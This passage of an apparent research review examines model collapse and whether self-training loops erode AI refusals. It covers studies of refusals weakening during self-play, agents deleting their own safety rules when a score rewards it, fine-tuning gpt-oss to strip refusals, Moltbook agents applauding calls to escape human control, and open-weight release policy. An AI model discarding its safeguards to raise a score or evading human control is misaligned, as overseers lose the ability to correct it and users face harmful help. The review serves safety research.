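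The same result can count for or against collapse, depending on how collapse is defined. Alemohammad and colleagues ran an experiment on generated faces in 2023 in which the error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same curve as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had levelled off. The OPT-125m results can also be read both ways. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the error did not grow without limit and rare content did not disappear, but the models began to write strange text of their own.

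Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect catastrophic or unlimited increases in error in frontier models, because developers keep old data and continue to improve its quality. They do expect models to lose some rare content, but consider it unclear how much or how quickly. They add that researchers have not worked out how keeping old data affects the definitions that aren't about average error. This gap is important for safety because a model could lose an uncommon but valuable behaviour with hardly any change in its average error.

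Their argument against studying replacement is that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. This is convincing for pretraining, which is what they discuss, but weaker for fine-tuning, where a developer can easily generate new answers each round and discard the old ones.

### Filters that narrow the data

Keeping old data protects against random errors, which partly cancel out, but not against a filter that favours the same kind of example every time. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in institutions such as hospitals and banks, which often can't share their records. If such an institution filters synthetic data by comparing them with its own records, it keeps examples that resemble local cases and removes realistic examples of cases that are common elsewhere.

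Qiao and colleagues prove that if the filter always selects the samples closest to a fixed target, the variance falls to zero even when the training set retains everything, including the original data. The original data become an ever smaller share of the total. The variance shrinks at least as fast as a power law, $t^{-\psi}$, where $\psi$ is larger for a stricter filter.

Even a mild filter that keeps the 84% of samples nearest the centre of a bell curve halves their variance. When each generation trains only on the filtered output of the last, less than 1% of the variance remains after seven rounds. When the data accumulate, $\psi$ is one half and about 11% remains after 100 rounds. Without a filter, accumulation with 100 samples per round would preserve about 98% of the variance on average, however long it continued, according to a formula that Qiao and colleagues take from earlier work.

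The proof assumes a simple filter that scores examples lower the further they are from a single ideal, and a model that starts fairly close to that ideal. Real filters can reward several kinds of answer. But the main idea carries over to language models, because a judge that favors one style of answer, or recognizes only some kinds of good answer, also misses some of what it should keep. As a partial remedy, Qiao and colleagues propose that institutions build a shared reference without exchanging raw records. This reduced the loss of diversity in their experiments.

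Selection can also improve synthetic data, as it did for the web passages described earlier. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which examples that had passed a check were sometimes more useful than the full set of human-written data. A filter can also select for variety. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained image generators on their own pictures. Models that started with 32,768 real photographs produced new images at first, but after several rounds they could only copy their training data. Models that started with fewer began copying sooner, and those that started with 1,024 did so from the first round.

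Variance, the overall spread of the pictures, predicted this copying poorly. Entropy, which here reflects how tightly the pictures cluster, predicted it much better. Variance stayed fairly stable while the pictures gathered into many small clusters, so someone checking only variance could have missed the problem. Choosing training pictures that were less tightly clustered slowed the decline.

### When models learn from one another

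A developer may use one model to write data for another, and text from many companies' models mixes on the web. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) shows which models in such a network will collapse, for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models. In the network, an arrow runs from one model to another if the second learns from the first. A stable source is one that doesn't change, such as a supply of human data or a model that is no longer being trained.

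A model is unstable if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source. Wu and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the models that collapse are exactly the unstable ones and those that learn from them, directly or through other models. They say a model collapses when its error grows without limit relative to the error it would have with the same amount of real data.

Suppose three models learn only from one another, and a fourth learns from human data and from one of the three. The first three collapse. The fourth does too, even if most of its training data is human, because errors that grow without limit eventually overwhelm any fixed share of good data. But a model trained entirely on synthetic text does not collapse if all of that text traces back to stable sources.

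A small change in which models learn from which can determine whether they collapse. In one example, five models and a source of human data form a hierarchy with a model that never changes at the top, and none of the models collapses. If the top model starts learning from the one below it, all five collapse. This suggests keeping a fixed source in the chain, such as an old version of the model.

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, find that exchanging data also makes models more alike, even when each has its own source of real data. A group is more likely to be stable when its members use less synthetic data and when feedback around closed loops is weak. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that differences between models reduced collapse in experiments where one to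 16 language models were retrained on their combined output. If differences do protect models, those that learn from one another may gradually lose that protection.

### A few rounds or many generations

Theory mostly predicts slow change, yet some experiments have produced repetitive text within a few generations. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that reusing a random seed can cause this. A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, in this case which tokens it draws. In the program they used, giving a whole batch of requests one fixed seed meant that every request got the same random draws, and that the same draws returned in every generation. Phrases that those draws happened to select entered the training data, became more likely after training, and were then selected again.

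When StableLM-2-1.6B used the same random seed for every request and generation, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. When the seed changed between generations, the share was still 0.95, and when each request had its own seed, it stayed near 1. Separate seeds also prevented the rapid loss of variety in the six other models that showed it. Seed sharing has probably affected published work. In data from an earlier study of collapse that used a 27-billion-parameter model, three quarters of the examples from one generation were texts that appeared 54 to 60 times each, which is roughly what a shared seed would produce. A shared seed can't explain the OPT-125m results, because they came from beam search, which doesn't normally make random draws.

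Even without the fault, Liu and Han observed some rapid damage. Five of their eight models, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters, drifted slowly, but the other three became incoherent within three generations. One of them wrote jumbled words in the second generation and long strings of punctuation in the third. Its variety score stayed almost perfect because each piece of nonsense was different. Most of these results come from a single run per model with one training recipe, so they show that quality can fail quickly but not how often it does.

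Suppose a developer runs three rounds of ordinary fine-tuning with 2,000 new samples in each, and every round's data replaces the last. According to the formulas, random sampling would typically remove about 0.15% of a bell curve's variance and move a behaviour found in half of all replies by about two percentage points. Three rounds are therefore too few for the takeover of one behaviour, the disappearance of all variety or the theorem about networks to be relevant. Keeping old data would help modestly, by limiting the error in the mean to 1.4 times its first-round value instead of three times.

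A developer who plans only a few rounds has more reason to examine the filter for bias and test for rare behaviours than to worry about the slow accumulation of sampling error. A behaviour with a rate of 0.1% would have a 14% chance of being missing from any one round's data. The mild filter that keeps the central 84% of samples would remove seven eighths of the variance in three rounds. Over hundreds of rounds, sampling error matters too, and so does whether the original data remain in the training set.

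## Does theory predict that refusals disappear in a closed loop?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from the loss of rare content than the research on model collapse does. They argue that a group of AI agents cannot do three things at once: keep evolving, stay completely isolated from human input, and stay as safe as it was at the start. They call this the self-evolution trilemma. If they are right, a developer who removed people from the loop should expect the models' refusals to weaken over time, whatever tasks they were practising.

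### The argument from lost information

Let $\pi^*(z)$ be the probability that a perfectly safe system would give to a text $z$. Nobody can write this distribution down, so it serves only as a reference. Wang and colleagues assume that nearly all of its probability lies on a set $S$ of acceptable texts. Let $P_t$ be the distribution of the texts that the agents train on after $t$ rounds. Wang and colleagues measure its distance from the ideal by the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, P_t)$, which is large when the agents seldom write what the ideal system would often write.

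In each round the agents pool their output, and a filter of their own may discard some of it. They draw $N$ texts from what remains, and each agent retrains to make those texts as probable as possible. Let $\Theta_t$ stand for the weights of all the agents. The group is isolated if anyone who knows the current weights would learn nothing more about the next ones from also knowing the human standard:

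$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t) = 0.$$ That standard shaped the first models, but afterwards it can reach later models only through earlier ones. The result is a chain,

$$\pi^* \to \Theta_0 \to \mathcal{D}_1 \to \Theta_1 \to \mathcal{D}_2 \to \Theta_2 \to \cdots,$$

where $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the data for round $t$. The data-processing inequality, which earlier limited what a model can learn from its own text, also applies here. No link in the chain can pass on more information about the standard than it received:

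$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t).$$

The inequality is "less than or equal to", so it rules out a gain but doesn't establish a loss, which has to come from sampling.

### From missing samples to fewer safe replies

Let $A$ be a set of safe texts that matter to the ideal but that the agents rarely write. By the earlier calculation for rare behaviours, a round's data will contain none of them about 37% of the time if $P_t(A)$ is $1/N$. Wang and colleagues then assume that when the data contain neither $A$ nor anything close to it, training makes $A$ less likely on average:

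$$\mathbb{E}[P_{t+1}(A)] \le (1-\eta)\,P_t(A) + r_N.$$

Here $\eta$ is the fraction lost, somewhere between 0 and 1, and $r_N$ is a remainder.

The lost probability must move either to texts outside $S$, which makes unsafe output more common, or to other texts inside $S$, which leaves the agents safe but less varied. Both changes increase the divergence from the ideal. Wang and colleagues conclude that isolated evolution "typically" degrades safety, a more careful claim than the "always vanishing" in their subtitle.

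### Losing information is different from becoming harmful

The inequality is trivial unless more than one standard is possible. Suppose there are two kinds of request, and the standard is equally likely to forbid help with either one. A model that refuses the forbidden kind and answers the other carries one bit of information about the standard, because its behaviour reveals which kind is forbidden. A model that does the reverse also carries one bit, but it answers every harmful request. A model that refuses everything carries none, yet it never gives harmful help. The amount of information a model carries about the standard therefore doesn't determine whether it gives harmful help.

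The divergence has a similar weakness as a measure of safety, because it can be much larger for a model that always refuses than for one that writes unsafe text too often. Suppose the ideal system uses ten wordings of a refusal equally often. A model that uses one of them 91% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time still always refuses, but its divergence is about 1.85. A model that writes unsafe text 10% of the time where the ideal system would do so 1% of the time, and otherwise matches the ideal, has a divergence of only about 0.07.

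The sampling step accounts only for losses. If a model copies its data exactly and $A$ starts at $1/N$, the 63% of rounds that include $A$ raise its share by an average of 58%. These gains cancel the losses, so unfiltered resampling leaves $A$'s expected share unchanged. The step also applies to any rare text, safe or unsafe. In a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests, harmful answers are much rarer than refusals, so chance is more likely to eliminate the harmful answers, as long as harmful requests keep coming up.

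Continued evolution also doesn't have to destroy information. A group could include an unchanged copy of its first model, whose weights would preserve all the first model's information about the standard. The inequality would then hold with equality forever, whether or not the other models used that copy.

Wang and colleagues also appeal to the second law of thermodynamics, comparing safety to an ordered state that decays without energy from outside. The analogy is not part of their proof, and it fits poorly because collapse usually makes text more orderly. They themselves describe an agent stuck on one repeated reply as having reached "perfect order".

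The remaining result is that the system will move away from the ideal if an important kind of safe text is already rare, nothing like it enters the data, and training then erodes it. That is plausible, but the conclusion follows mostly from those conditions.

### Two small systems over twenty rounds

Wang and colleagues also ran two systems of agents built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds each. In the first, which used reinforcement learning, a questioner wrote questions, a solver trained on them, and the solver's results were then used to train the questioner. In the second, one agent per round discussed a topic with all the others, and the system saved a summary in memory for later use.

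After every round, they tested the agents on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions on topics such as health and law, and on 50 harmful requests that an automated method had altered to get past refusals. With reinforcement learning, the share of successful attacks rose steadily, the average harmfulness of the replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell. With memory, resistance to attack declined more slowly, but accuracy on TruthfulQA fell more steeply.

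A starting score of 3.6 means that the altered requests already got past the safeguards much of the time. The test therefore shows that weak resistance to attack became weaker, but it doesn't show how often the agents would have refused plain requests. The half-point change is equivalent to about six of the 50 replies moving from the lowest rating to the highest. The steady trend makes chance a less likely explanation, but 50 requests is a small sample.

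A bigger problem is that the experiment had no comparison group. Without a similar system that received human corrections, we can't attribute the decline to isolation. The experiment's design suggests another cause. The reinforcement-learning system follows the method in *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), which rewards the solver only for matching the expected answer, so nothing in the reward favours declining a request. Dr. Zero also uses an outside search engine that returns passages from Wikipedia. The memory system is modelled on *EvolveR* (2025), whose instructions let an agent retrieve documents. Systems with those features would not be closed to human text. Neither system fits the proof's assumption of retraining on a random sample either, since one learns from rewards and the other accumulates notes.

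### What Moltbook can show

Wang and colleagues' other evidence comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only that opened in January 2026. They call it "a representative closed multi-agent ecosystem." In the threads they describe, agents joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism, and others applauded a post by an account named WinWard that urged machines to break free of human control. In a thread about destroying human civilization, some agents added details instead of objecting.

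The forum was not closed. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to separate agents running on their own from those with a person intervening. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person intervened. Of 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% kept a regular rhythm and 54.8% were clearly irregular. Crustafarianism began with an irregular account. WinWard was one of four accounts that together wrote about a third of all comments, nearly all of them on a single day, which Li takes as evidence of a coordinated bot operation. Timing is indirect evidence, because technical problems can also disrupt a schedule. But Li also cites security researchers who found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists who found that people could post directly as any agent.

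Even a truly closed forum would be weak evidence for a theory about retraining, because reading a thread changes an agent's context but not its weights. The threads are also selected cases, and there is no measurement of how the same agents behaved before. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) sets a more suitable standard by counting only the changes that sustained interaction causes beyond an agent's own drift and outside influences.

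The cases do show that agents can't be relied on to correct one another, since several went along with posts they should have challenged. However, *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month, found that agents objected when others broke a community's norms. It also found that agents' posts matched their assigned personas less and less as they interacted, which is a kind of drift, but in personas rather than safeguards.

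### When refusals are at risk

Refusals can be lost when harmful requests never enter the training data. A group of models that writes only mathematics will produce no refusals, however many samples it draws. The proof's assumption then applies in every round, and the important quantity is $\eta$. If training removed 1% of a behaviour per round, 82% would remain after 20 rounds; at 5%, 36% would. This number can't be derived from theory or from the models' own text, since the models may stop writing refusals but still refuse when a user asks for something harmful. Only tests with harmful requests can measure the loss.

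Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, measured refusal rates during training in three small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The models initially refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. Each was trained for 500 steps with two methods, one designed to improve mathematical reasoning and the other Absolute Zero, the self-play method. On a test of 520 harmful requests, refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps, then levelled off at around 70% to 75%. If they had kept falling at the same proportional rate, they would have reached about 60% by step 500.

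These results extend the self-play experiments by Shao and colleagues to starting models that refuse much more reliably. They support the prediction that safeguards weaken without support in the data, but not the prediction that safeguards disappear. It is uncertain whether the plateau would last. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), the safety of agents that reused stored experience also fell quickly and then levelled off, but it fell further in runs of more than 800 steps, and no model returned to its original level of safety.

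The other danger is a filter that rewards something that conflicts with refusing. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) separated this effect from chance in agents that edit their own written instructions while the model's weights stay fixed. In most of the runs, each round tested the deletion of one of four overlapping safety rules on a batch of tasks, and the result determined whether the deletion was kept.

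Where the rules barely lowered the agent's score, a test that accepted any higher score let through 48% of the proposed deletions, mostly by chance. Five of its six runs ended without enough rules to prevent the agent from misusing other people's passwords. A test requiring a statistically significant improvement accepted 4% of deletions, and all six of its runs kept that protection. Chance could only remove rules, because no round included a proposal to restore one.

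The stricter test failed in a second setting, where one rule lowered the agent's success on harmless tasks by about 15 percentage points. With batches of 20 tasks, all six runs stayed protected. With batches of 40, all six lost their protection, because the larger trial measured task success precisely enough to detect that the agent did better without the rule. The safeguards here were written instructions, so the numbers don't carry over to trained refusals, but the same distinction applies to any filter. Changes accepted by luck can gradually remove a safeguard that doesn't affect the score, whereas the filter consistently favors removing one that lowers it.

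A different formal account puts these errors at its centre. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), a gate accepts or rejects each change to a model's weights, and $\delta_n$ is the probability that it accepts a dangerous one at step $n$. If the sum

$$\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3 + \cdots$$

has no upper limit, unsafe changes accumulate. A constant error rate of 1% is already enough, since it lets in about one dangerous change for every hundred proposed. A gate that grows ever stricter can keep the sum finite, but it may also turn away so many good changes that improvement stops. This is a more useful kind of limit than the trilemma because it depends on an error rate that someone could try to estimate.

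### The same loop without refusals

The data-processing argument applies to competence as well as safety. If $\pi^*$ stands for correct answers in chemistry or programming, the chain and the inequality are unchanged. A model that had already lost its refusals would therefore also risk losing competence in a closed loop. Rare knowledge could drop out of its data, its answers could become less varied, and errors that its own filter tended to keep could spread. After enough rounds, it could become bad at helping with any task, including harmful ones.

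A few rounds do not always do this. Yue and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter search agent raised its average accuracy from 30.4% after the first round to 32.6% after the third. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 36.6% to 37.2% and then slipped to 36.0%. In *EvoCoT* (2025), the average score of one small reasoning model rose from 63.6 to 66.7 over two rounds and did not improve in a third. In *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), an agent that answers questions about images improved for longer, from 84.3 to 91.1 on a visual search test over five rounds.

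All three studies trained ordinary models on legitimate tasks, and the first two also used outside material (search results in one, supplied questions and answers in the other), so they are only indirect evidence about a model without refusals. But they suggest that usefulness can hold steady or rise over the same few rounds in which refusals weaken, so collapse can't be relied on to make such a model harmless in time.

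### Judges that change along with the model

Testing these predictions over many rounds is difficult when the judge changes too. Gong and colleagues point out in their survey that a stricter judge can give a higher risk score to a model that hasn't changed, and a judge adapted to the model's own output can become more lenient. They recommend scoring saved versions of the model with both the old and the new judge. A fixed judge avoids this problem but can miss new kinds of failure. Adding a second judge helps less than it seems to if both learned from similar data and miss the same failures.

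They also propose a direct measure of whether selection favours risk. Suppose a system proposes several updates, and let $r_k$ be the measured risk of update $k$. If $q(k)$ is its share of the proposals and $p(k)$ its share after selection, the shift is

$$\Delta_{\text{sel}} = \sum_k p(k)\, r_k - \sum_k q(k)\, r_k.$$

If two equally common proposals have harmful-action rates of 10% and 30%, a filter that always picks the second raises the risk from 20% to 30%. Calculating this effect requires records of the rejected proposals. With those records, a researcher could tell a harmful filter from a model that was proposing worse updates, but they can't do so from Wang and colleagues' results.

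Gong and colleagues' other main request is a frozen twin, a copy that starts in the same state and faces the same tasks but does not update. *SEABench* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. Across three base models, agents that updated themselves had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts, or 32%, while agents that did not update had 833, or 24%. But the updates responded to pressures such as user satisfaction, so the result concerns self-improvement in general rather than isolation.

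Testing the trilemma would require at least one more group that receives the same updates plus regular human correction. Researchers could then vary whether the data includes harmful requests and whether the reward penalizes refusing, to see which of these conditions a closed loop needs before its refusals decline.

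## How much danger does the loss of refusals add?

The danger added by losing refusals depends on what the model can do once it agrees, and on what people could have done without it. A falling refusal rate doesn't measure that danger by itself. If a model agrees to explain how to do something harmful but gets it wrong, its answer doesn't make anyone better able to do it.

### Willingness and ability

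Suppose a model attempts a share $c$ of some set of harmful requests, and a share $s$ of its attempts would be good enough to help. It then gives useful help with a share $cs$ of the requests. If it loses all its refusals, $c$ becomes 1 and the increase is

$$s - cs = (1-c)\,s.$$

If a model attempts 1% of harmful requests and is competent at 40% of them, removing its refusals raises the share of requests where it gives useful help from 0.4% to 40%. If it is competent at only 1%, the share rises from 0.01% to 1%. Removing refusals adds no danger if the model already attempts every request, however skilled it is.

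The calculation treats the model's ability as fixed, but retraining can raise or lower it. Data that a model generates mostly rearrange information already in its weights, so training on that data can make rare successes common but can't supply missing facts. Those facts have to come from outside the model, and in biology they often come from laboratory results.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to measure $s$ directly. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that determined attackers need not use that version, since they can retrain it. They therefore made versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that no longer refused and were as capable as possible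 in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who can't build a comparable model from scratch.

The test was meant to show whether such a model would reach "High", a danger level in OpenAI's rules for assessing its models. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High in both areas.

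In biology, refusals had been hiding some of the model's ability. On a set of long written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%. But most of the other biology tests used harmless questions that the released model already answered. On one of these tests, on finding errors in laboratory protocols, the altered model still did worse than experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to web browsing.

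On one of OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than a version of o3 that also had no refusals. It scored lower on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models were about equal on average. The altered model generally scored higher than the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but mostly by small margins. Those models had not been altered in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates its lead.

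The cybersecurity results were different because the original gpt-oss never refused in those tests. In the formula, $c$ was already 1, so removing refusals could add nothing. Further training raised the model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and other ways of drawing out its skill added at most four percentage points. No version did better than o3. In five simulated computer networks, none of the models, including o3, succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches.

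On some puzzles, gpt-oss succeeded only rarely. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. They think that many attempts might be feasible for well-resourced people working offline, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Training that made rare successes reliable would therefore increase the danger without adding any knowledge, although Wallace and colleagues' own training had little of this effect.

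### From the test to the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues report that their findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

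The High threshold concerns absolute risk, or how dangerous a model is, while the comparison with other open models concerns marginal risk, or how much danger a release adds to what people can already download. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone. Suppose a developer may release any model that scores no more than three points above the best open model so far. Ten permitted releases in a row could then raise the best score by 30 points.

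The study may also have underestimated the worst case. Its training datasets were fairly small and its tools simple, and attackers might gain more by resuming pretraining with material that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as proxies for dangerous ones, and some had margins of error of several points. OpenAI also evaluated its own model, though outside experts commented on the method.

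### What has changed since 2025

The 2025 result was reassuring because gpt-oss was no better overall than o3, and o3 was below High. Being close to the best closed models no longer implies being below High. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. With suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without step-by-step human direction.

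Open models have improved quickly too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them on hacking tasks and simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The stronger of the two was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates the model's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

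Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better still. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together in July 2026, shortly before its weights were due to be released. One test was a simulated attack on a small company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On average it got through 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. In 41 tasks on exploiting software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in about half.

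An open model can now sometimes complete a kind of task that gpt-oss could not do at all, though the results aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's networks in 2025 were different. The simulated network had a deliberate weakness and no defenders, which makes it much easier than most real targets.

As with gpt-oss, refusals did little to limit what these models did in the tests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and AISI found that safeguards largely did not interfere with its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Losing the remaining refusals would therefore add little danger in cybersecurity, because these models are limited only by their skill.

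An open model can also offer more help than the gap in skill suggests. The institutes measured the full ability of the US models with their outer safeguards turned off, but the public has to use those models with the safeguards on. A less skilled open model that attempts every request may therefore help an attacker more than a more skilled closed one.

If the four-to-seven-month lag held, an open model with cyber skills like Astra's would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models have made since April 2026. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare while the strongest systems are available only with safeguards.

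The joint tests covered only cybersecurity, but the loss of refusals may matter more in biology. AISI finds in its trends report that AI models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. In 2025, the altered gpt-oss fell short of experts at a closely related skill. If open models also come to outperform experts, their refusals will block more ability than they did then, and $(1-c)s$ will be larger.

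### Why outside filters stay behind

A hosted model's filters run on the developer's computers, but people who download a model run it on their own computers. The developer can also supply a filter, but it is a separate program, and the model works without it. OpenAI warns that businesses using gpt-oss may need to add their own safeguards to match the protection built into its hosted products.

Developers who release a model's weights also lose the means to notice and correct problems. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4o, a hosted model that OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside testing found that the update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Nobody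 can monitor everyone who runs an open-weight model or cut off those who misuse it.

That leaves the refusals in the weights, which people can also remove. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers there and at the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 open-weight models and found that modification could remove the safety protections from all of them.

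Self-training adds little danger from a determined attacker with an open model, because removing refusals was never the main obstacle. But a company that lets an agent learn from its own work may accidentally weaken the agent's refusals. It may not notice that customers without the expertise to retrain a model can now get harmful help.

### Arguments over release

Supporters of open release can point out that people already have many capable models. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that before two US releases in October 2026, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western ones. Withholding one more model of the same strength would hardly slow an attacker. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the US should make safer open models a national priority, or it will leave the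 field to China.

Open models also have benefits. Hospitals and companies can run an open model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers can examine its weights. Much of the evidence on where refusals sit inside a model, including comparisons of base and safety-trained versions, exists because developers published both versions. *Open Technical Problems* adds that open models spread power more widely, and that DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

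The main argument against releasing an open model is that nobody can reverse the release. A developer can restrict a closed model that turns out to be more dangerous than its tests suggested, but can't do this with an open model, and attackers can keep finding better ways to use it. The argument that a release adds little danger because people can already download a comparable model also fails for the first open model to pass a dangerous threshold.

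Developers have responded in different ways. In October 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company cited security and performance. Moonshot instead tried to make its open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less capable of hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights. Moonshot still describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as its most capable open-weight model in its size class, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026).

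Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, writes that the US government's voluntary safety review of new frontier models reportedly exempts US companies' open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, writes that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models unless they are frontier models.

The US exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a review before release matters most when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. A developer can delay choosing between publishing the weights and keeping them private for good. *Open Technical Problems* recommends more work on staged release, in which a developer first gives people partial access and watches for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

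## What can stop a model's own data from undoing its safeguards?

A model's own data can undo its refusals by the direct route only if five conditions hold, so a defence needs to break only one. Developers can keep a dangerous capability out of the model, or avoid carrying it over to a new model, so that later training has nothing to bring back. They can add a training objective that preserves refusals while the model learns something else. They can also control the self-training loop by deciding what enters the data, who judges it and when training stops. The other route, forgetting, doesn't require the model to write anything harmful, so filtering out harmful text can't prevent it.

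### Keeping the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the first approach in *Deep Ignorance*. Their experiment produced the tenfold improvement that the Singapore Consensus cites. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all of the text and the others on versions without most of the documents on dangerous biology.

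Their filter has two stages, because running a classifier on every document would take too much computation. First, a program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the flagged documents and discards those it classifies as dangerous, so a harmless article that mentions pathogens can stay. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the pretraining text.

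O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the model judged each answer separately and couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities.

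They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

In another test, closer to accidental loss of safeguards, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models knew no more about dangerous biology afterwards. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working under the same training.

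Self-training should restore even less, because a model that never learned the facts can't write them into its own data. The exception is an agent that also reads outside text. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so an agent that trained on its own search results might gradually learn what its developers had filtered out. However, the retraining experiment suggests that it would need a lot of relevant text.

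O'Brien and colleagues point out that people with the same search tool could find the passage themselves, so the model would add little. They also see a possible use for this weakness in hosted models, where a provider could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge and withhold it from everyone else. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied text together.

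In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not many, and someone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Good training data may be harder to get, since the documents and tests for this harmless stand-in cost more than $200,000 to produce. The models were also less capable than other open models of their size, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to follow instructions.

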